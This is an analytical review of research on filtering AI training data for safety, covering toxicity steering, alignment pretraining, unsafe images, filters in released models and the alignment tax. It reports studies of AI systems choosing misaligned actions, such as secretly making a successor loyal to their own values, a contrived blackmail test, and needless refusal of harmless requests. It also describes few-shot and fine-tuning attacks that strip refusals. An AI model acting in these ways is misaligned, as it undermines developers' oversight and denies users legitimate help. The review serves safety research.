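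The main method of detoxification was steering, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way while the model is writing. The table compares clean text with the mix that worked best, which was 10 percent 4chan. It gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, and loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss (nats) |
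|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the toxic text made the model more toxic, as expected from Longpre's results. With steering, the model trained on unfiltered text was both less toxic on ToxiGen and more capable. It needed only weak steering to score below 20, with a loss of 2.65 nats, while the model trained on clean text needed strong steering and had a loss of 2.88. By the refitted Chinchilla law, that 0.23-nat difference is roughly equivalent to losing three quarters of the model's training text.

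The advantage is much smaller on RealToxicityPrompts. At a toxicity of about 20, the increase in loss is 0.07 nats smaller with the toxic mix, and at about 14 the two models are nearly equal.

The result doesn't depend entirely on steering. Direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, reduced ToxiGen toxicity to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10 percent mix, with almost the same loss. Fine-tuning on example answers left a much smaller gap between the models (39.3 against 37.6). Li and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts, which succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 10 percent mix. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

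Their explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions to represent them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap for concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is the direction of a concept, scaled to length 1. In a toy model, the overlap for a rare concept dropped sharply as examples of it became more common. If toxicity has a direction mostly to itself, a developer can suppress it without disturbing much else.

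This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the steering and would then have a more toxic model than one trained on filtered data.

### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared removing harmful web pages with putting them to other uses. The researchers scored pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They then gave every model assistant training that included refusals, followed by a little training on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Harmless training like this often weakens refusals. Finally, they counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

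A model pretrained on all the web text complied 38.8 percent of the time, and one pretrained only on pages with a score of 0 complied 43.8 percent. Adding the mildly harmful pages, rewritten by a language model to explain the harm, lowered the rate to 33.6 percent. Dialogues based on the worst pages, in which an assistant refuses a request, lowered it to 25.1 percent, and essays on the ethics of such requests lowered it to 20.0 percent. The full method, which also put warning tags in harmful passages, lowered it to about 8 percent.

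Maini and colleagues report that the models trained on rewritten text did about as well as the unfiltered model on nine standard tests. Their introduction mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, but they found none when they tested the models on harmless requests that sound harmful.

They argue that a model can't learn to handle harmful requests if it has never seen anything harmful. That may be part of the explanation, but it isn't a general rule, since Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered one did. Keeping only the pages with a score of 0 also discards far more than dangerous text. And a five-point difference between two training runs is weak evidence for a theory.

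O'Brien and colleagues retested two of these models, one unfiltered and one filtered for toxic and harmful text. Their general test scores were about the same. When the researchers fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model resisted the training only slightly better. It did considerably worse against few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and the model continues the pattern. Filtering therefore seems to have made the model easier to mislead with examples and to have had only a small effect on resistance to fine-tuning, positive or negative depending on the test.

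### Why filtering works better on knowledge

These results seem to conflict with the same team's success in filtering biology text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the outcomes differ because of what each filter has to prevent. Knowledge of virology is precise and comes from a small set of documents, so removing them leaves the model without it. Toxicity and a willingness to help with harmful requests are tendencies that don't depend on particular facts, so a model can pick them up from text the filter missed, a few examples in a prompt or a short period of fine-tuning.

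The hypothesis fits the evidence on toxicity reasonably well and explains why Longpre's and Li's results don't really conflict. Filtering makes a raw model less toxic because the model imitates its training text. But filtering doesn't remove the model's ability to write an insult, and it leaves the model with a poorly defined concept of toxicity for the developer to train against.

### Removing and adding text about AI

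In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about a different tendency. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or overpower people, and a model playing an AI assistant might imitate those systems. The researchers used O'Brien's unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model and trained three others with the same architecture for comparison.

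The first model was trained on data filtered with a blocklist, which removed general discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals of non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data and 7.9 percent of the annealing data, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace what was removed.

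The other two models trained on all the original text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's described AI systems behaving well in the same situations, often after considering the alternative. The documents included news stories, research papers and science fiction, with nearly 2,800 of each kind for every situation.

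The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One of the two was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI system's own ends against its developers' wishes. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and the misaligned choice is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's own values. Some questions were based on articles and others on textbooks, and the synthetic documents covered only the situations in the article questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

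| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, so the distinction between knowledge and tendencies isn't absolute. But adding good examples helped far more, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions. The added text about misaligned AI had no effect on those, so the 6-point increase on the article questions may mostly reflect their overlap with the documents.

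All four models then had the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The model trained on text about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues note that this resembles Li's result, in which exposure to bad behaviour also made it easier to train away.

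The models were small, and they were tested on choosing between two written options. The added documents nearly state what an AI system should do, so a model could learn to pick the right answer without becoming any more trustworthy when it acts on its own. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning for reasoning. The added text did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

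### Whether adding text costs less than removing it

Tice's team also measured general ability after post-training. The table gives percentage scores on four of the seven tests and the average of all seven, calculated from the rounded scores. The last two models received only about 500 million synthetic tokens, either during annealing or in a short stage after it.

| Training text | MMLU | School science | School mathematics | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
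|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49.3 |
| Text about AI removed | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 47.9 |
| Aligned text added throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 44.7 |
| Aligned text added in annealing | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47.1 |
| Aligned text added after annealing | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47.4 |

By this measure, filtering lowered the average score by 1.4 points, less than the 4.6 points lost when text was added throughout training. Half of the 1.4-point drop came from a single test of spelling and word structure. Tice and colleagues put the loss from adding text at 2 to 4 points and describe MMLU as largely unchanged, but MMLU scores fell by six points in both models that had the text added late in training.

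The added text seems unlikely to have caused such losses directly. It made up 1 percent of the total and replaced none of the original text, and documents about well-behaved AI systems should hardly affect whether a model knows which household tool to use. The paper suggests that the original web dataset was already tuned for several of these tests, so any change would tend to lower the scores, and that shuffling the data differently may have mattered. The team trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much of the difference, or of the 1.4-point loss from filtering, is noise.

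The benchmarks also barely test knowledge of AI, which the filter was most likely to damage. Only one small MMLU subject, on machine learning, covers it. An assistant that knows little about AI would be less useful to a lot of people.

Adding text has a clearer advantage in safety gained. On the article questions, it lowered the share of misaligned answers by 36 percentage points before post-training, compared with 14 for filtering, and doing both worked about as well as adding text alone. Added text is also easier to revise, because a developer can apply the new text to an existing model, while changing a pretraining filter requires training a new model, which took about 20,000 H100 hours here. After post-training, the model that had the text only in the last 1 percent of training gave misaligned answers 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model that had it throughout.

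For behaviour, adding text late seems the better option, though it lowers benchmark scores by perhaps two points, a loss that further work might reduce. The same approach doesn't seem to work for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers with deliberately corrupted facts to try to confuse the model about dangerous subjects. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on their other tests it did not improve on filtering and sometimes weakened the protection.

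### Filtering examples in post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the part of post-training that uses example answers. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), most of the safety-relevant traits of Gemini models come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, not from later reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend the claim to other companies' models. If a trait comes from the SFT examples, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it.

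Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which Josh Engels and Neel Nanda posted in June 2026, reports that naively filtering supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for safety properties frequently works "surprisingly poorly". The post examines three traits of a Gemini model that had only SFT: expressing negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. It discusses seven possible reasons the filtering fails.

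Research on a related problem suggests one reason: the examples responsible may look harmless. *DataShield* (2026) notes that standard toxicity filters miss ordinary-looking examples that weaken a model's safety training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared two filters on a public post-training dataset. The filter that used a language model as a judge removed nearly the same share of each of three mathematics collections, between 15.4 and 15.6 percent. The gradient-based filter removed from 7.9 to 19.4 percent, and in one collection it tended to pick out word problems solved through a chain of arithmetic in prose.

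The paper doesn't claim that such problems cause the damage, but the collection with the highest removal rate came from GSM8K, the same word problems that weakened refusals in Maini's experiment. If ordinary mathematics is part of the cause, a filter strong enough to remove the trait would also remove useful mathematics training and reduce capability at a stage where the developer has few examples to spare.

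### Unsafe images

The cleanest measurement of how behaviour depends on the amount of bad data comes from image-generation models. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 8 million images, varying the share that a classifier judged unsafe for violence, nudity, hate or similar content. They gave each version 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to elicit unsafe images.

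| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering did not measurably worsen results on three standard measures of image quality and of how well images match their prompts. It removed only 1.2 percent of the original collection, so a large decline would have been surprising. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1 percent of each model's images were unsafe, whatever its training data.

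The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6 percent unsafe output when mixed into 8 million images and 26.2 percent when mixed into 1 million. Training for twice as long on a fixed mix barely changed the rate. These results resemble Gu's finding that a language model's memory for facts depends on their share of the text. They also suggest that developers with larger datasets don't need to remove a larger fraction to get the same effect.

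But filtering never made the output safe. Friedrich and colleagues tried discarding every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 14.7 percent of the collection, and 13.6 percent of the output was still unsafe. When they used real photographs and other web images instead of the AI-generated ones from the main experiment, 23.1 percent of the output was unsafe even after filtering. This is probably because the model can combine harmless elements into a harmful picture when a prompt asks for it, much as O'Brien's filtered language models could use biology that the prompt supplied.

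Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained for safety lowered the floor on unsafe output from 16.6 to 9.6 percent, a larger reduction than the strictest data filter achieved. The gain from filtering was also fragile. When the model trained without any unsafe images was trained further on a small collection of entirely safe ones, its unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points.

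## Evidence from released models

The largest language model in the safety-filtering experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, while developers now release models with hundreds of billions. Some of those developers filter their pretraining text, so their models might show the capability cost at full scale. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, lists pretraining filtering as one of five current safeguards, along with post-training, monitoring, access control and testing before deployment. Developers of open-weight models have more reason than others to filter, because they can't monitor or restrict a model once people have downloaded it.

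### What developers disclose

OpenAI gives the most specific account. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes classifiers that remove child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI treats this filtering as an extra layer of defence and does most of its safety work after pretraining, because filters can't identify harms that depend on context. It reused the weapons filters for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names hazardous biosecurity knowledge as the main target, but its account of the filtering doesn't state how much text the filters removed.

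Other developers give less detail. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make harmful output less likely, but gives no figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists "deduplication and classification" as filtering methods. This description is too general to show whether the models' training data went through a filter like the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues tested. Anthropic doesn't use its removable modules, GRAM, in production. Maiwald and colleagues count Meta's Llama 3 among the production models with filtered pretraining data.

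Beam, a more recent open-weight model, has 501 billion parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates, sexual and similar content, and personal information from the training data. It left filters for individual harms to future models. Beam scored 48.5 percent on a test of routine molecular biology, where 33 percent is enough to beat the median expert.

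Of these descriptions, only OpenAI's name weapons as a target. Most of the others concern privacy, sexual content or harmful output in general, so "filtered for safety" often doesn't mean that the developer removed any dangerous science. None of the developers mentions removing a whole technical field. OpenAI lists code and mathematics among the key ingredients of GPT-4o's training data because it considers them useful for teaching reasoning.

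Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, attributes the lack of detail to competition and worries about copyright. She told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter their data, but "who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

### Why there is no measured cost

Measuring how much a filter reduced a model's capabilities requires comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, as in the controlled experiments. None of these developers' documents includes such a comparison for a released language model. Without knowing how much data was removed, outsiders can't even estimate the reduction using a scaling law.

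A large developer could afford to train an unfiltered copy of either gpt-oss model to measure how filtering affected its capabilities. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100 hours to train gpt-oss-120b. At 4 dollars an hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues assume, an unfiltered copy would cost about 8.4 million dollars. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, took almost ten times less compute, so a copy would cost roughly 900,000 dollars.

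Comparing models from different developers can't isolate the effect of filtering. For example, Reflection AI tested both Beam, which had no weapons filter, and gpt-oss-120b, which had one, on biology. But Beam is four times larger, uses more than four times as many parameters for each token and came out a year later. Any of these differences could easily outweigh the effect of the filter.

Released models show that strong general performance is compatible with some filtering. For example, gpt-oss-120b at its longest reasoning setting scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, 80.1 percent on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 92.5 percent on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. These were good results for an open-weight model in 2025.

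The health results are more informative, since medicine is close to the filter's target. On HealthBench, which uses realistic conversations about health, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched OpenAI's much more capable o3 and clearly beat o4-mini. So the filter can't have removed much of the medical knowledge that such conversations need. It could still have removed some more specialised knowledge, and post-training may explain the good score.

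A moderate loss could also go unnoticed among the other differences between models. On a version of MMLU in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3 percent and o4-mini averaged 85.2 percent. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether filtering caused any of that gap, and most of it probably has other causes, such as model size or the languages in the training text.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) claims more than this evidence supports. It describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available, "with no cost to performance on unrelated tasks". That claim is based on recent experiments, not on released models. The experiments on language models detected little or no loss, but their tests could have missed a moderate one. The framework also warns that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities, and this warning is better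 supported.

### What happened with gpt-oss

OpenAI has published one check on what its filtering achieved. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how dangerous a skilled attacker with a large budget could make gpt-oss-120b. They also disclose that, in preparing the data, OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half in addition to applying the weapons filters.

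Wallace and colleagues tested whether cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training had made it worse at biology. They compared it with o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide their biology ability. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict, although the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better. They conclude that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

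*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites this as a case of ineffective filtering and suggests success may depend on the details of the implementation. That seems right for the halved datasets. The conclusion is less secure for the weapons filters, because the halving is the only difference in data that Wallace and colleagues mention. OpenAI may have applied the same weapons filters to o4-mini, in which case the comparison doesn't test them.

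In theory, halving the training data on a subject should have little effect on a model's capability in it. With the data exponent of the refitted Chinchilla law, halving raises the data-dependent part of the loss on that subject by only 29 percent, far less than near-complete removal would. Repeating the remaining half can make up for most of that increase. A large model would also still see many facts often enough to learn them.

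The result is poor evidence that filtering can improve safety without reducing capability, since neither seems to have changed much. Any filter that removes too little data to affect the model will show no capability loss.

Wallace and colleagues also examined what an attacker could do with gpt-oss despite the filtering. They gave the model further reinforcement learning on biology tasks, with access to a web browser. The retrained model was worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Filtering may have contributed to these limits, but the experiment can't separate its effect from the model's general weaknesses. The browser also let the model look up facts missing from its training data, a weakness of filtering that O'Brien and colleagues had also found.

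Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since having less of it made no visible difference. This inference is reasonable for the halved datasets, because the model had already trained on the other half, but it doesn't extend to anything the weapons filters removed completely.

### Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Biology models are the clearest released cases because their developers report which categories of data they excluded. Evo 2 was trained on the DNA of many species, but its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open was trained on proteins, and its developers excluded a large set of viral proteins.

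Biological sequences are much easier to filter than text. Public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can select viruses by their labels. Web pages have no such labels, so strict text filters remove useful text by mistake, which is a much smaller problem with sequёnces.

Maiwald and colleagues, citing Hayes and colleagues, report that the exclusion made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but only slightly worse for other proteins. They found the same pattern in their own controlled study of protein models. In the two largest models, filtering slightly improved predictions of which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other.

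Evo 2 has no unfiltered counterpart, and as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filter. In 2025, Black and colleagues trained it further on viral genomes that the filter had excluded and improved some of its dual-use capabilities, so the filter's effect can be at least partly reversed. The further training may have recovered most of the lost ability or only a small part of it.

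"Little loss on other tasks" also does not measure the loss to virologists, who need the model for the forget domain itself when they design a vaccine or track a new variant.

### The side effect in DALL·E 2

An older case from image generation shows that a filter can do harm that ordinary capability tests would miss. In 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company set its classifiers to catch nearly all of these images, even if they also caught many acceptable ones, because it reasoned that teaching a model something later would be much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's rules.

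OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same settings. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already drew more men than women, and the filtered one drew men almost exclusively.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared word counts in the captions of DALL·E 2's training images before and after filtering. The word "woman" had become 14 percent less frequent and "man" 6 percent. OpenAI suspects that the original data showed women more often than men in sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9 percent, which seems small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. The shift may have been larger among images of that kind,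 or the model may have amplified it.

OpenAI corrected the problem by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained a simple classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If $P$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to "unfiltered", the image's weight is

$$w = \frac{P}{1-P}.$$

An image with $P = 0.8$ belongs to a type that is four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so it counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rules, and the aim was to restore broad categories. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1 percent of their original values, and the filtered GLIDE model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had revealed the bias.

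Which images were removed seems to have mattered more than how many. In a separate step, OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and human judges slightly preferred pictures from a model trained without them.

A developer could use the same correction for text. If a virology filter also removes a third of the immunology papers, the developer could give each remaining one 1.5 times the weight in training. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the documents that their weaker filter removed. But reweighting can't restore a subject that the filter removed entirely. It could also increase the influence of the dangerous documents that the filter missed, since these probably resemble the removed ones and would get high weights.

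OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next version of the model, the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. The change also suggests caution about using released models as evidence, because developers can loosen a filter when they notice its drawbacks. Released models were therefore probably trained with filters whose known drawbacks their developers were willing to accept.

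## Weighing the alignment tax against the safety gain

Whether a filter is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents and what legitimate users lose, not just on whether the developer is willing to accept its drawbacks. AI researchers have debated this kind of tradeoff since before ChatGPT, though mostly in relation to post-training.

### Forms of the tax

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In *aligning adds time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compared two projects with the same ideas and computers. One takes every shortcut, while the other is careful enough to have a better than one-in-four chance of success. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Much of his argument relies on analogies with other engineering, such as NASA software that is almost free of bugs and costs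 100 times as much per line.

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano wanted a name for the gap between an AI system that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, he distinguished between finding ways to bear the tax, for instance by getting developers to coordinate, and trying to reduce it.

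Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into lower performance, added development expense and delayed release. Data filtering can cause all three, because the model loses knowledge, the developer pays for labelling and engineering, and training may have to wait until the filter works.

Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra compute a model needs when people use it. If the safer model has to answer every question twice to match the other model's answers, the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40 percent, which counts the first attempt as extra.) This measure works poorly for filtering, because a model that never learned a fact usually won't find it by trying again.

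Any of these drawbacks can drive customers away. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch between language models. More people adopted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney than DALL·E 2, which had stricter safeguards, though the products also differed in other ways. The tax can also be negative, as when most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to the raw model.

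### What post-training costs

InstructGPT is the best-known early example of a positive alignment tax. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings, and people preferred the result to the original GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, but it did worse on several public tests. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that this worried the company because developers are less likely to adopt a safety technique that makes models worse at tasks people care about.

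*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning reduced the performance losses on every test. With this change, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse in translation and on two reading tests. The whole procedure took less than 2 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

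Losses were much larger in more recent experiments on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One version of the training examples contained long reasoning, and the other contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

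| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The direct refusals made the model very safe by this measure but worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff seems unavoidable with this training sequence. But their recipe was crude, going through the safety examples five times without mixing in any mathematics or ordinary text. Mixing in other text had repaired most of InstructGPT's losses. The results also varied between models. With the long-reasoning examples, a second model lost only one point on GPQA, while a third lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

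The measured damage also depends on which abilities researchers test. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B two stages of safety training. Its score on a test of resistance to harmful requests rose from 56.6 to 99.9. Its MMLU score fell by about two points, from 71.1 to 69.0, but its score for following detailed instructions fell from 67.3 to 43.3. Users would notice that loss immediately, but MMLU, the main general test in the filtering experiments, would have missed nearly all of it.

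Newer methods remove the part of each safety update that would harm other abilities. In Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, the corrected update is

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r,$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient for safety and $g_r$ is the gradient for reasoning. If the two point in compatible directions, the product $g_s \cdot g_r$ is positive or zero and nothing changes. If they conflict, the formula subtracts the conflicting part. This protects reasoning only approximately, because it treats each training step as very small.

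The method works well on average. A 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, programming and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters also became much safer, and their averages on the general tests rose slightly. The paper's claim that the safety tax is effectively eliminated goes too far. The 7-billion model lost six points on one programming test, and part of the tax shifted from wrong answers to refusals. In tests of needless refusal, the model refused 48 percent of harmless requests, up from 5 percent before safety training. A version that also trained on harmless requests still refused 22 percent and was slightly less safe.

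*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. These results support that advice.

### How filtering compares

O'Brien and colleagues' two main filters lowered MMLU scores by 0.1 and 1.7 points, whereas Huang's safety training lowered reasoning scores by 7 and 31 points. Comparing these losses directly is unfair to post-training, because the models, tests and safety goals all differ, and better methods have since removed most of the loss that Huang measured.

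The two taxes also affect different people. Post-training can make a model less helpful to everyone by disturbing its reasoning or teaching it to refuse too much, while a narrow filter mostly affects people who work on the removed subject or closely related ones. A developer can redo a bad round of post-training with fairly little compute, but correcting for a filter that removed too much requires further training on the missing text, or even a new pretraining run.

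A filtered model still needs post-training to become a useful assistant and to refuse harmful requests on other subjects, so the alignment tax of filtering comes on top of the tax of post-training. But filtering might reduce the post-training tax a little. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model was easy to teach to refuse health questions, so a developer might need less refusal training for a subject the model barely knows. Nobody seems to have measured whether less refusal training would preserve any capability.

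### The tax in calendar time

Restating the tax as a delay gives a sense of its size. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so the same result takes a sixth of the compute a year later. If a safeguard has the same effect as losing a share $c$ of the training compute, better algorithms make up for it in

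$$365 \times \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{\ln 6}\ \text{days}.$$

The table applies this to a 1 percent tax and to several compute-equivalent costs from the filtering and masking experiments.

| Loss | Share of compute | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| An assumed general loss | 1% | 2 |
| General subjects, selective gradient masking | 6% | 12–13 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment, biology-only filter | 7% | 15 |
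| Roughly the largest loss that MMLU could easily have missed | 15% | 33 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment, selective gradient masking | 38% | 97 |

A delay of two days is trivial next to the months that developers spend on training and testing a model. The delay also doesn't accumulate. If every new model has the same 1 percent tax, each is two days behind where it would have been. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, the delay would be a little over three days.

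Above all, the conversion hides losses confined to one field. On medical text, Rathi and Radford's document filter caused a 30-fold slowdown and their token filter a 7,000-fold one. At sixfold progress a year, those are delays of 1.9 and 4.9 years. If 1 percent of users needed medical knowledge and waited 4.9 years for it, and everyone else waited no time, the average delay would be 18 days, which matches neither group's wait. The actual delay may be longer than 4.9 years, because Ho's estimate concerns general capability, and better algorithms can't easily extract medical knowledge from a corpus that lacks it.

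The formula also omits engineering delays. If a developer postpones a training run by a month to build and check a filter, the loss is 15 times that from the 1 percent tax. Leike recalls that InstructGPT's post-training took about nine months the first time, and that OpenAI could later do the same work in three. A first filter will probably also take much longer than later ones.

### When a filter is worth its cost

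A filter is worth having if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it takes away:

$$p \times H \times m \times r > B$$

Here $p$ is the probability that, over the model's lifetime and with no safeguards, someone would use it to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise. $H$ is the harm from that catastrophe, $m$ is the share of such attempts that other safeguards would miss, and $r$ is the share of those missed attempts that filtering would stop. $B$ is everything that legitimate users and the developer lose.

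Nobody knows these values, so the numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose $p$ is one in a thousand and $H$ is a trillion dollars. Suppose also that monitoring and refusals miss 5 percent of attempts for a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service. For an open-weight model they miss 90 percent, because the developer can't monitor its use and attackers can train away its refusals.

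Suppose also that biologists lose benefits worth 20 million dollars and that the filter costs 5 million dollars in compute, or 1 percent of a 500-million-dollar training run. Then $B$ is 25 million dollars for either model.

If the filter stops 60 percent of the remaining attempts, the expected harm prevented is 30 million dollars for the closed model and 540 million for the open-weight one, a difference due entirely to $m$. The benefit only just covers the filter's cost for the closed model but easily covers it for the open-weight one.

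However, attackers can reduce $r$. A search tool can put the missing facts in the prompt, and anyone with suitable text can retrain an open-weight model, which costs tens or hundreds of dollars at the sizes tested so far. Suppose search halves the share of attempts that the filter stops, and retraining reduces it from 30 to 10 percent. The break-even probability is the value of $p$ at which the filter's benefits equal its costs.

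| What attackers can use | Share stopped, $r$ | Harm prevented, closed (million dollars) | Break-even $p$, closed | Harm prevented, open-weight (million dollars) | Break-even $p$, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 60% | 30 | 1 in 1,200 | 540 | 1 in 21,600 |
| Search | 30% | 15 | 1 in 600 | 270 | 1 in 10,800 |
| Search and retraining | 10% | Attackers can't retrain it | – | 90 | 1 in 3,600 |

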